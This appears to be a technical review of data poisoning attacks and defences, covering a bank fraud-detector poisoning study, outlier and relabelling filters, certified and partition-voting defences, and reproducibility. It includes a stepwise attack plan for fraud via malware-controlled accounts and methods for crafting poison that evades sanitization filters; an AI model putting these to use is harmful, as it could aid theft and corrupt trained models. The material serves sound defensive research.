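A real bank decides which transfers were fraudulent and records any fraud it misses as honest. An attacker can therefore poison the training data through undetected fraud, without editing the training file. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) builds an attack around this process and tests it on transfers from an Italian bank.

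Their main dataset has 475,767 transfers by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. The honest transfers are real, but nearly all of the frauds, which make up about 1% of the total, are synthetic. The dataset records the customer, the recipient's account, the time, the amount and details of the internet connection for each transfer. The researchers derived 174 candidate features from these, such as how much the customer had sent to the same account in the past 30 days.

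The attacker has infected the devices of 30 customers with malware, and can watch their transfers and make new ones in their names. The attack then runs for two months:

1. Study each victim's past transfers.
2. Plan a transfer whose time and amount fit the victim's habits.
3. Score the plan with a substitute detector. If it looks suspicious, lower the amount and try again, or give up once the sum is too small to be worth stealing.
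4. Send the transfer. If the bank flags it, the bank protects that customer and the attacker loses the victim.
5. If the transfer goes through, wait for the bank to retrain on it as an honest payment, and then return to step 1 with larger sums.

A black-box attacker knows neither the bank's features nor its model, and trains a substitute model on transfers from 2012 and 2013. A white-box attacker has an exact copy of the detector. The grey-box attacker, who knows the features and the retraining schedule, had no consistent advantage over the black-box attacker.

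Paladini and colleagues attacked six detectors and averaged the results of three simulations for each setting. The "active learning" detector combines a random forest with an autoencoder. The table shows how much money the attacker stole using the greediest of three strategies when the bank retrained the detector every two weeks. The figures in brackets are the share of victims whom the bank eventually protected. The white-box attacker was never detected, with or without the defence.

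| Detector | Black-box | Black-box, with defence | White-box | White-box, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €62,549 (84%) | €54,517 (90%) | €279,612 | €210,141 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 (70%) | €36,243 (92%) | €871,092 | €360,892 |
| Neural network | €273,443 (60%) | €151,071 (76%) | €488,120 | €374,888 |
| Random forest | €65,107 (91%) | €4,330 (98%) | €347,093 | €126,509 |
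| Support vector machine | €349,876 (57%) | €30,637 (96%) | €1,029,231 | €161,967 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 (71%) | €0 (100%) | €468,046 | €146,059 |

Across the black-box and grey-box settings without a defence, the bank protected between 53% and 91% of victims, and the attacker stole between €41,995 and €388,342. Losses can be large even when the percentage of victims protected is high, because it counts victims rather than transfers. The random forest protected 91% of victims, but the median time to detection was ten days.

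Each detector was strict enough to catch at least 90% of ordinary frauds, but at most 21% of its alarms were correct. The substitute detector rejected about nine in ten of the attacker's plans before the bank saw them. The bank then accepted between 49% and 83% of the transfers the attacker sent.

The reported rates for black-box and grey-box attacks correspond to about 55 to 114 accepted frauds, so the poison made up only 0.011% to 0.024% of the dataset. These counts can't be compared directly with the few hundred documents that Souly and colleagues needed to poison a language model, because not all of the frauds succeeded as a result of poisoning.

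The attacker is good at evasion and would have stolen some of the money even if the bank had never retrained its model. Accepted frauds also enter the victim's transaction history, which makes later large transfers look more normal even if the detector's rules have not changed. The attacker also planned to raise the sums anyway, by up to 175% per round under the greedy strategy, so growing thefts alone don't prove that the model got worse.

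A run against a detector that never retrains would separate the effect of poisoning from that of evasion, but none of the four experiments includes one. The closest evidence is that retraining weekly instead of every two weeks generally made no substantial difference, which hints that evasion accounted for much of the attacks' success. But for the neural network under white-box attack, weekly retraining almost doubled the thefts in some settings.

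### The bank's defence and its false alarms

The defence of Paladini and colleagues tries to train the detector on such frauds before a criminal commits them. It takes random honest transfers and changes the details a thief can't copy, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection, but keeps the amount and time. If an altered transfer fools the current detector, it replaces the original in the training set, with the label "fraud". The defence then retrains the detector.

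XGBoost with this defence lost nothing in four of the six black-box and grey-box settings and at most €3,270 in the others. The defence did worst with the active learning detector. In one setting, the attacker stole 32% more money with the defence than without it. The paper's introduction gives this figure (31.89%) as the smallest reduction, but the detailed results show an increase.

The smaller changes are hard to interpret because each simulation picked new victims, some much richer than others. When Paladini and colleagues tested two defences based on anomaly detection against the black-box attacker, changes in the average sums stolen ranged from −19% to +46%, and they attributed such swings to the choice of victims. The 13% reduction for active learning in the table could therefore be due to chance, but the reductions of more than 90% for the random forest and support vector machine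 are far too large to be noise.

Using anomaly detection to remove outliers had no consistent effect because the poison consists of frauds that the attacker designs to resemble the victim's normal transfers.

The drawback is that false alarms rise by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. These are relative increases, so a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of honest transfers before would flag between 5.7% and 9.1% afterwards, or roughly 700 to 4,100 more in every 100,000 honest transfers. A bank would have to weigh the staff needed and the annoyed customers against the money saved, and the paper doesn't estimate the cost of either.

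The defence works mainly against an attacker's first fraud. Once one gets through, the bank struggles to stop the ones that follow. The defence also assumes that the bank has a clean dataset to start from and knows roughly how such attackers behave. Even white-box attackers, who could test their frauds against the defended detector, stole 18% to 84% less than without the defence. Paladini and colleagues leave attacks designed to beat the defence to future work.

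### How much of this the credit card dataset can reproduce

| Part of the bank experiment | On the credit card dataset |
|---|---|
| Missed frauds enter the training data as honest | Possible |
| Money lost to missed frauds | Possible, from the amounts |
| The attacker chooses time and amount | Only on paper, because other columns may depend on them |
| The attacker imitates a victim's habits | Impossible without customer identities |
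| An accepted fraud changes the victim's history | Impossible for the same reason |
| Two months of retraining | Impossible with two days of data |

The first two rows are enough for a modest experiment. The experimenter cuts the first day into blocks by time and trains a detector *M* on the first block with the correct labels. In each later block, a payment *x* with the true label *y* (1 for fraud, 0 for honest) enters the training set with the label

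$$\tilde{y} = y \cdot M(x)$$

where *M*(*x*) is 1 if the current detector raises an alarm. A fraud keeps its label only if the detector catches it. After each block the detector retrains, and at the end the experimenter measures recall and the money missed on the second day. A second run with all the true labels serves as the control that the bank study lacks.

This version has no attacker. To add one, the experimenter can insert extra copies of the frauds that got through, also labelled honest, as if a thief had found a pattern that worked and repeated it. Kulatilleke warns that one missed fraud can lead a detector to miss all similar ones. An advantage of exact copies is that their components come from real payments. A detector with 80% recall would miss only about 20 of every 100 frauds, so the experiment needs many repetitions with different block boundaries and random seeds.

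A poisoning test on this dataset would still exaggerate the danger in one respect, because banks often learn of a missed fraud later, when a customer complains or an investigator reaches the case, and can then correct the label. Showalter and Wu point out that many fraud studies ignore this delay. The dataset covers only two days of payments, which is too short a period to model it.

### Datasets with named features or customer histories

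Most of the alternatives in the literature are private. Kulatilleke lists real datasets from earlier studies in which the share of fraud ranges from 0.13% at an Irish institution to 20% at Chase Bank, and suspects that some owners adjusted the share before handing over the data. Paladini and colleagues also used transfer data from a bank, and remark that banks do not share such data publicly.

Lunghi and colleagues' generator is the closest match for a poisoning experiment. It simulates customers who pay at terminals, inserts frauds according to set patterns and keeps the meaning of every feature. An experimenter can calculate each customer's history, let the attacker choose only the amount and time of a payment, and recalculate the history after every accepted fraud. However, the simulated frauds follow hand-written rules, so they may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

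Two other public datasets provide some of what the credit card dataset lacks. The IEEE-CIS dataset, which the payments company Vesta supplied for a Kaggle competition in 2019, contains real online purchases over several months with partial card details, but it also hides the meaning of many columns. The Bank Account Fraud datasets of 2022 contain synthetic applications to open an account, so they have no payment histories. Their features are named, however, and include income and age, so an experimenter can rule out impossible records, such as an applicant with a negative age.

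## Testing a defence

A defence can fail in more ways than an attack can, so testing one takes more runs.

1. Train with the defence on clean data and compare the result with an ordinary model. The difference is what the defence costs when nobody attacks. If the defence needs trusted records, also train a model on those records alone.
2. Run known attacks with and without the defence, at several poisoning budgets.
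3. Run an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows how the defence works.
4. Keep every setting fixed and repeat the test on a dataset that played no part in choosing the settings.

One number sums up the second and third steps. Let *E*₀ be the error with neither attack nor defence, *E*ₐ the error under attack without a defence, and *E*_d the error with both. Then

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{E_a - E_d}{E_a - E_0}$$

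A defence that undoes all the damage scores 1, and one that makes matters worse scores below 0.

Every defence below relies on some property of the data or the poison, such as poison lying far from honest records. The defence works as long as that property holds, so an adaptive attacker tries to remove it. A new dataset may also lack the property.

### Removing outliers

Gradient attacks push poison records far from the clean ones. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes a defence that deletes records that look unusual for their class.

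1. Collect trusted records and divide them by class.
2. Choose a score for how unusual a record is, such as its distance to the nearest of 20 trusted records drawn at random.
3. Score the trusted records of each class and set a threshold that 99% of them stay below.
4. Delete every untrusted training record whose score exceeds the threshold for its class.
5. Train the model on what is left.

They tested five such scores on MNIST's 1s and 7s, with 800 training images, 800 trusted images and a linear classifier. The table shows the average error over ten random splits. The local density score compares the density of records around a given record with the density around its neighbours.

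| | No poison | 5% poison | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.7% | 8.7% | 21.0% | 39.1% |
| Distance to sampled records, 99% threshold | 3.9% | 6.2% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| Local density, 99% threshold | 4.1% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| Local density, 90% threshold | 4.9% | 8.8% | 10.8% | 15.5% |

At 20% poison, the distance score undid 91% of the damage and lost only 0.2 points on clean data. But the trusted set was as large as the training set it protected. A classifier trained on the 800 trusted images alone should have an error of about 3.7%, roughly half the error with the filter. The experiment shows that the filter finds this kind of poison, but a defender with so much trusted data would not need the filter. A more useful test would give the defender perhaps 50 trusted images.

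Label flips are harder for the filter to find because a flipped record keeps its real features. On Spambase, a collection of emails, flipping 20% of the labels raised the error from 11.2% to 18.0%, and the filter lowered it to 14.9%. It therefore removed 46% of the error the attack had added, compared with about 95% for gradient poison on the same emails.

### Correcting labels

The relabelling defence of Paudice and colleagues is meant to counter label flips. For each training record, it finds the *k* nearest other records. If the fraction of them that share a label is at least η, the record gets that label. The experiments used η = 0.5. With two classes, at least half of the neighbours always share a label, so this setting gives every record the majority label of its neighbours.

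The greedy attack tried flipping each label in turn, retraining the model each time, then kept the flip that did the most harm and repeated the search over the remaining labels. Flipping 20 labels out of 100 this way takes 1,810 training runs. Flipping 20% of the labels on all 13,007 training images of 1s and 7s would take about 30 million runs, which helps explain why the experiments used only 100 training images.

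The flips multiplied the error on the two digits by six. With relabelling, the error was only slightly higher than without an attack, and on Spambase and a set of breast cancer records it was about the same. On clean data the defence raised the error a little, because it also relabels some unpoisoned records near the boundary. The defender again needed trusted data, this time 100 records to choose *k*. A larger *k* worked better under heavy poisoning and a smaller one when there was little or none, so a defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget can't choose the best value in advance.

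The method assumes that wrong labels are scattered among correct ones. If the attacker flips most of the labels in one small region, the local majority is wrong and the defence gives the correctly labelled records there the wrong label too. Paudice and colleagues left such coordinated attacks to future work. The defence can also mislabel rare classes when there is no attacker. It labels a fraud as legitimate if most of the surrounding payments are legitimate, so it could erase much of the fraud class in the credit card data.

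Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, criticised both methods for depending on well-chosen thresholds. Their defence needs no trusted records. It trains a model on the suspect data, computes the probability the model assigns to each record's own label, and sorts the records by that probability. It then deletes the records below the point where the sorted probabilities rise most steeply, retrains, and repeats the process until the result stabilises.

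The defence was tested on seven small datasets, including one of 100 training images of 1s and 7s and another of 300 training images of 1s, 5s and 6s, with up to 10% poison. It reduced the rates of false alarms and missed poison by at least 50% compared with earlier defences. It works only if the model has learned from the clean majority of the data without fitting the poison, so training was stopped early. It also treats improbable examples as poisoned. Ordinary classifiers barely recognise the 52 user-to-root records in NSL-KDD's training set, so this defence would probably delete many of them.

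### Attacks designed to pass the filters

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that common filters assume poison lies far from clean data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) had already tested attacks that take this assumption into account. They attacked linear support vector machines protected by one of five filters, each of which deletes the most suspicious 5% of every class.

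| Filter | What it deletes |
|---|---|
| Sphere | Records far from the centre of their class |
| Slab | Records far from their class centre along the line that joins the two centres |
| Loss | Records that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| Main directions | Records that differ from the rest in directions where the data hardly vary |
| Nearest neighbours | Records far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

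The attacker does not know which filter the defender will use, so the poison has to pass all five. Putting many poison records in almost the same place helps them pass the last three. Each record then has close neighbours, the group creates a main direction of its own in the data, and fitting the whole group lowers the model's training loss more than fitting one stray record would. Koh and colleagues proved that this clustering does not weaken the attack in a simplified setting. For a two-class support vector machine, if the region that the filter allows is fixed and convex (without dents or holes), two distinct poison points, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set could. A defender could delete exact copies, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise.

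The sphere and slab filters depend on the class centres, which hardly move when 3% of the data is poisoned. The attacker can therefore calculate the region these filters permit and search inside it for the most harmful place to put the poison.

The fastest of their three attacks first finds bad parameters for the victim by training a model on the clean data plus some mislabelled test records. The 2023 attack of Lu and colleagues also starts from bad parameters. On the Enron spam data, the fastest attack took 27 seconds to raise the error to 17%, while a gradient attack needed 286 minutes. The next table shows the strongest results with 3% poison, measured against whichever filter limited the attack most.

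| Dataset | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| MNIST, ten digits | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Dogfish | 1.3% | About 8% |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 0.7% | Hardly changed |

The Enron training set has 4,137 emails, so the attacker added about 124. If all of them passed the filter, the roughly 213 emails it deleted were all unpoisoned.

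Older attacks did much worse against the same filters. One that also kept its poison within the permitted region reached only 10.0% on Enron, because the loss filter caught much of the poison. A defender who tested the filter only against that attack would have thought it fairly good.

The filters still have some value. Without any filter, the best attack that Suya and colleagues ran on Enron added 31.9 points to the error, compared with about 21 here, although the attacks differ. The attacker also had many advantages, including knowledge of the test data and the victim's training method. When the victim trained with a different loss function, or passed through the data only once, the loss filter reduced the damage considerably, but the other four filters still failed.

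### A ceiling on every attack of one kind

A defence that withstands every attack tested may still fail against a new one. Certified defences therefore try to prove a limit on the damage any attack could do. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* does this for a defender who applies the sphere and slab filters and then trains a linear model.

The argument takes three steps. If the training set is large and the model simple enough, the loss on test data is close to the loss on the clean training data. That loss can't exceed the loss on clean and poisoned data together, because no record has a negative loss. And since training picks the model with the lowest total loss, any other model gives a ceiling for it. With *n* clean records *D*_c, poison *D*_p amounting to ε*n* records, and *F* the region that the filter allows,

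$$\max_{D_p \subseteq F}\,\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p) \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)\Big]$$

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any permitted record. With 30% poison, the ceiling is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. A misclassified record has a hinge loss of at least 1, so at most about 9% of clean records can be misclassified.

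The method finds a low upper limit on the damage from poisoning by repeatedly picking the permitted record with the highest loss and adjusting the model to fit it better. The records it picks also form an attack, which shows how far the limit is from what an attacker can achieve. For 1s and 7s with 30% poison, the certified limit was an error of 7%, and no attack tested exceeded 4%.

Besides similar training and test loss, this guarantee assumes that deleting honest outliers hardly changes the model. In the illustrated version, the filters' thresholds lie at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter would discard about 30% of honest records, which makes this assumption doubtful. The loss must also be convex, which rules out neural networks. Calculating the ceiling requires the clean data, so the ceiling can help judge a design before use but can't certify a model trained on suspect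 data.

The most serious condition is that the filter uses the true class centres, which a real defender has to estimate from data that may contain poison. On the two digits, estimating the centres made little difference with up to 5% poison. With 30%, the attacker could shift one centre sideways, which turned the slab so that the filter accepted records the original would have rejected. The error reached 40%, almost six times the certified limit for a defender who knows the centres.

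### Voting over separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence that works with neural networks and assumes nothing about what poison looks like. The defence divides the training set into *k* partitions that share no records, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on each test record. Inserting or deleting one training record changes only one partition, and therefore at most one vote.

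For this to hold, a record's partition must depend only on the record itself. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide by *k* and use the remainder. If they assigned images to partitions in order, one inserted image could move all the later ones to different partitions. They also sort the images within each partition and fix the random seeds, so that the same data always produce the same model.

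Let *n*_c be the number of votes for the winning class *c*. The vote can't change as long as the number of inserted and deleted records is at most

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The formula divides by two because one changed vote can lower the winner's count by one and raise the runner-up's by one. Ties go to the lower-numbered class, so the term **1**[*c*′ < *c*] is 1 if the rival class has the lower number and 0 otherwise.

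Suppose 250 models vote on an image of a 3, with 150 votes for "3", 60 for "8" and the other 40 spread over other digits. The prediction is guaranteed to stay the same if up to 45 training records are inserted or deleted. In the worst case, each change moves one vote from "3" to "8", so 45 changes would leave both with 105 votes, and "3" would win because ties go to the lower digit. If the runner-up were "2", it would win that tie, and the guarantee would cover only 44 changes. Altering a record counts as one deletion and one insertion, so a guarantee of 45 changes covers only 22 altered images.

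With more partitions, an attacker must overturn more votes, but each model has less training data. The last column below gives the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Partitions | Images in each | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
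| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

A model can learn something about digits from twenty images, so MNIST can be split into thousands of partitions. On CIFAR-10, the defence is about 25 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18. Its guarantee there covers nine changes to the training set, or four altered photographs, while the attacks in the CIFAR-10 benchmark alter 500. The vote may well withstand more than nine changes in practice, but the proof does not cover them.

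If the attacker can change only labels, each model can also learn from all the images without their labels. With this training, half of the CIFAR-10 test images were safe against 392 flipped labels, at an accuracy of 89.0%. The clean-label attacks described earlier don't meet the label-only condition because they alter the images.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data. If it does, the vote on an image stamped with the trigger is wrong even without poisoning, and the proof only certifies that wrong answer.

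Later work extended the guarantee somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) changed how the data are divided. *Run-Off Election* (2023) added a second round of voting between the two leading classes, which raised the share of certified images by up to 4.79 percentage points on MNIST and 4.73 on CIFAR-10. If the conjecture of Wang and colleagues is right, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few records as possible. Much larger gains on CIFAR-10 may therefore depend on a learning method that can recognise a class from a few dozen examples.

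### The trouble with rare classes

An 80% training set from the credit card data has 227,845 payments, of which 394 are frauds. Splitting it into 250 partitions puts about 911 payments in each, with an average of 1.6 frauds. By chance, about 52 partitions would have no frauds and about 81 would have only one. If a model can't learn to detect fraud from a single example, more than half of the 250 models would classify every payment as honest, and the majority vote would never be "fraud".

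An ensemble that detects no fraud can still have a high certified accuracy on the credit card fraud dataset. If all 250 models vote "honest" every time, each result survives 125 changes to the training data, and the certified accuracy is 99.83%. A test on this dataset should therefore report how many frauds the vote both catches and certifies.

With 20 partitions, each model would get about 20 frauds, but no result could survive more than ten changes. NSL-KDD has the same problem when the experimenter keeps all five classes, because at most 52 of 250 models would have a user-to-root record in their training data.

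One compromise is to give every model all the confirmed frauds and divide only the payments labelled honest among the models. Each inserted record labelled honest still affects only one model, so the proof covers an attacker who adds undetected frauds to the data. It does not cover an attacker who can add records falsely labelled as fraud or remove real frauds, because those changes affect every model.

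### Defences made for a single attack

Beta Poisoning is an attack on linear models that produces poison unlike any discussed so far. It mixes several real images of one class, weighted to make the mixture as typical of that class as possible, and labels the result as the other class. The poison images therefore lie close together near the centre of the class they were mixed from.

*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* proposes four defences based on that observation. One flags records whose nearest neighbours are unusually close, which is the reverse of outlier removal. Another compares the most common label among a record's nearest neighbours with the most common label among twice as many neighbours, because poisoned records cluster tightly and the larger group takes in clean records of the other class. The other two flag records that lie near the centre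 of the class opposite their label, one by clustering and one with a distance threshold.

The close-neighbour rule and the distance threshold scored 1.0 for precision and recall on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Clustering also scored 1.0 for both measures on MNIST and came close on CIFAR-10, while the comparison of neighbourhoods raised more false alarms.

A perfect score is weaker evidence when the defence was designed around the same attack used to test it. Older filters would miss Beta Poisoning, but they catch scattered outliers that the close-neighbour rule would miss. An attacker who knew the rule could spread the poison out a little to evade it, though this would weaken the attack. Only an adaptive test would show by how much. The rule might help somewhat against the tightly packed poison of Koh and colleagues, which relies on the same closeness to get past other filters.

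A defence that flags tightly clustered points as poison could also flag clean data. Floods and scans in NSL-KDD consist of many nearly identical connections, which may be closer together than any poisoned points even after exact duplicates are removed.

### Moving a defence to another dataset

A defence that works on one dataset may not work on another, as the results for the distance and density filters suggest. Local density had the lowest error of all the filters on Spambase but was the worst choice on MNIST, probably because density is hard to estimate from only 800 images with 784 features each. DUAD, an intrusion detector that cleans its own training data, performed well on NSL-KDD but not on newer traffic.

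*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) follows the fourth step of the procedure by tuning defences on CIFAR-10 and then applying them unchanged to GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs with 43 classes of unequal size. It also uses several backdoors at once, seven on CIFAR-10 and six on GTSRB, each aimed at a different class. In total, the poison makes up about 8% of the CIFAR-10 training data and 10% of GTSRB's.

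Their own defence, BaDLoss, watches how the model learns. Some backdoor images are easier to learn than ordinary ones and others are harder, so the defence looks for any unusual course of learning. The defender adds 250 images known to be clean, trains for 30 epochs and records the loss of every image after each one. If *s*ᵢ is the resulting list of losses for image *i*, and *G*ᵢ is the set of the 50 clean images with the most similar lists, the image's score is

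$$a_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{g \in G_i} \|s_i - s_g\|$$

The defender deletes the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

| Average attack success rate | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| BaDLoss | 7.98% | 10.29% |
| Average of the other defences | 64.48% | 84.28% |

BaDLoss performed almost as well after the move, although one of the backdoors still succeeded on each dataset. Spectral Signatures, which deletes the 15% of examples in each class that stand out most in the network's last layer, was the best of the older defences on CIFAR-10 but failed on GTSRB. Another defence had a low attack success rate on CIFAR-10 only because it deleted so much data that the model's accuracy fell to about chance.

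Testing several attacks together also changed how dangerous some of them looked. On traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger had no effect when used alone, but succeeded more than 90% of the time when used alongside the other attacks.

BaDLoss discards 40% of the training data. If 8% of the CIFAR-10 images are poisoned, at least four in five of the discarded images are clean. This loss is tolerable in a balanced dataset with 5,000 images per class. In the credit card data, frauds are likely to be among the records with the most unusual loss trajectories, so the defence might delete most of them. The trusted sample would also need to be chosen carefully, because a random sample of 250 payments would contain no fraud about 65% of the time, and every fraud would then look abnormal by comparison.

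Two datasets of small photographs also differ only modestly from each other. The table below shows how well each of the four datasets meets these defences' assumptions.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NSL-KDD | Credit card data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes | Partition voting, relabelling, deleting a fixed share of the data | Roughly true | True | Roughly true with two classes, false with five | False |
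| Meaningful distances | Outlier removal, relabelling, the Beta Poisoning defences | Mostly true for pixels, since digits are centred and similar in size | Poor for pixels; better for a network's features, which poison can distort | Depends on how the experimenter scales byte counts and encodes protocols | Easy to calculate, but nobody can check what a distance means |
| Poison that looks unusual | Outlier removal, the loss filter, BaDLoss | True of simple gradient attacks, false of adaptive ones | False to the eye for clean-label poison, though its course of learning may differ | False for boundary-pattern poison, which the detector accepts as normal | False for undetected frauds that imitate honest payments |
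| A trusted clean sample | Outlier removal, choosing *k* for relabelling, BaDLoss | Easy, because anyone can check a digit | Harder, because people overlook small changes to pixels | Needs an expert, or faith in the simulation's labels | Hard, because some frauds go unnoticed and a small sample may contain none |

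## Comparing results across papers and reproducing them

Suppose one paper reports a 92% success rate for a poisoning attack and another reports 69%. Before concluding that one attack is better, a reader needs to know whether the results are reproducible and whether chance or differences in set-up could explain the gap. If the papers used different datasets, the two figures may not measure the same thing.

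### Repeating a published experiment

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) call a result reproducible if another team can obtain it with the same data and code. To measure how often this is possible, they collected 744 machine learning papers that four leading security conferences published between 2013 and 2022. They searched for each paper's code, followed its instructions, spent up to an hour fixing problems and trained models for at most ten hours. They counted a result within 5% of the published figure as a success.

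They found code for 298 of the 744 papers, or 40%. Of these programs, 56% did not run and 20% reproduced the published results. The successful reproductions cover about 60 papers, or 8% of the total. The time limits probably explain some of the failures.

A tolerance of 5% would be too loose for many poisoning results. If a paper reports that poison lowered accuracy from 99% to 96%, a repeat in which the poison had no effect would score about 99%, which is still within 5% of the published 96%. Anyone repeating a poisoning experiment should compare the size of the drop as well as the final accuracy.

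Many papers also lacked the details needed to recreate the code. Of these, 267 gave no hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the number of layers. Only 22% of the published programs set a fixed split between training and test data, and 17% came with a trained model. One paper cited a dataset that exists in several versions without naming the one used.

Some conferences now have committees that test authors' code. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how many papers came with code after the first of the four leading conferences set up a committee in 2020, although code that had gone through a committee seemed to work more often. In a follow-up, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied four more applied conferences. The follow-up covered over 2,000 papers, according to *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025) from FICS,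 a University of Florida institute. At one of these conferences, ACSAC, 90% of the published programs eventually went through a committee, but only 40% ran.

Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, had a language model do the tedious work of installing the software and trying to run it. It succeeded for 28% of the programs that people had been able to run. The paper dates from March 2026, and newer models will probably do better.

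Code that runs may still be hard for others to build on. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 sets of research materials whose key claims independent evaluators had reproduced. According to ISI's *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (2026), the researchers still found significant room for improvement.

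A program can run without errors and still reproduce its authors' mistakes. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the same four leading conferences for ten common flaws, and every paper had at least three. Counting partial cases, the data did not properly represent the security problem in 90% of the papers, and training used information that would not be available in practice, such as the test data, in 73%. Authors discussed only 22% of the flaws in their papers.

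Arp and colleagues chose papers that covered a wide range of topics, so these percentages are not estimates for the whole field. But when they surveyed the papers' authors, all 49 who replied agreed that their own work might have at least one of the flaws. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the list before designing an experiment.

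### Files, splits and seeds

The first step is to specify the exact data file. This takes more care for NSL-KDD and the credit card fraud dataset than for the image datasets, because several versions of the tabular data circulate.

*creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015), on the data site OpenML, contains all 284,807 card payments. A later OpenML upload with a similar description, *Credit Card Fraud Detection Dataset* (2024), contains only a 10% sample, with about 49 frauds. A test set made from 20% of that sample would contain about 10 frauds, so each missed fraud would lower recall by about 10 percentage points.

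The full copies on OpenML can also lead to different experiments. The 2015 version marks the time column as a row identifier, and another, *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, lists it as a column to ignore. A program that follows these settings trains on 29 features instead of 30 and drops the column needed to split the payments by day.

Repeated rows are another source of differences. In the 2015 copy, each of the 28 hidden components has 275,663 distinct values. The identical counts suggest that about 9,100 payments repeat all the components of another payment. Two experimenters who remove duplicates will get different datasets if only one of them requires the time and amount to match as well.

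The official NSL-KDD download is unavailable, so researchers depend on other people's copies. Saad (2025) published a copy, *NSL-KDD Dataset*, with a checksum for each official file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character changes.

The checksums identify Saad's files, but these are probably not identical to the originals. The sample rows that Fraunhofer FKIE displays are about 150 characters long, so 125,973 of them would take up about 19 MB, while Saad's training file is 14.7 MB. Someone may have saved the numbers in a shorter form, such as 0 instead of 0.00, which would change the checksum but not the data. Someone may also have removed some of the data. Counting the rows, columns and records per class is a quick way to check.

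In the original NSL-KDD files, the second-to-last column is the class label and the last is each record's difficulty score from Tavallaee and colleagues' 21 classifiers. An experimenter who leaves the score among the features gives the model information that would be unavailable for new traffic.

The University of New Brunswick expected NSL-KDD's manageable size to make results from different papers "consistent and comparable", since researchers wouldn't have to pick a random sample. However, many researchers ignore the official split, and a random split gives much higher accuracy. Publishing a list of the records in each part makes clear which split a paper used.

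Random numbers can determine a poisoning experiment's data split, the records that the attacker poisons, the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Publishing the seeds lets others repeat these choices, but publishing the poisoned records themselves is safer, because a new software version may generate different numbers from the same seed.

A fixed seed makes an experiment repeatable, but it does not show how much the result depends on luck. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, note that the strength of a backdoor attack often fluctuates widely when the experimenter repeats it with a new random choice of images to poison. Suppose an experimenter makes *m* sets of poison and trains *k* models on each. If σ_P is the standard deviation between poison sets and σ_T the standard deviation between models trained on the same set, the average result has a standard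 error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{mk}}$$

If the choice of poison set and the randomness in training each add a standard deviation of 4 points to the result, ten models trained on one poison set give a standard error of 4.2 points. Training one model on each of ten poison sets lowers it to 1.8 points with the same number of models, because this also averages over the choice of poison.

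### Is the gap larger than chance?

For a targeted attack, each trial succeeds or fails. If a share *p* of *n* independent trials succeed, the standard error of the success rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to the two rates from the beginning of the section.

| Success rate | Trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 100 | 2.7 points |
| 92% | 30 | 5.0 points |
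| 69% | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 69% | 10 | 14.6 points |

The standard error of the difference between two separate experiments is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 100 trials each, the 23-point gap between 92% and 69% has a standard error of 5.4 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the 92% came from 30 trials and the 69% from 10, the standard error would be 15.4 points, and chance alone could easily produce the gap.

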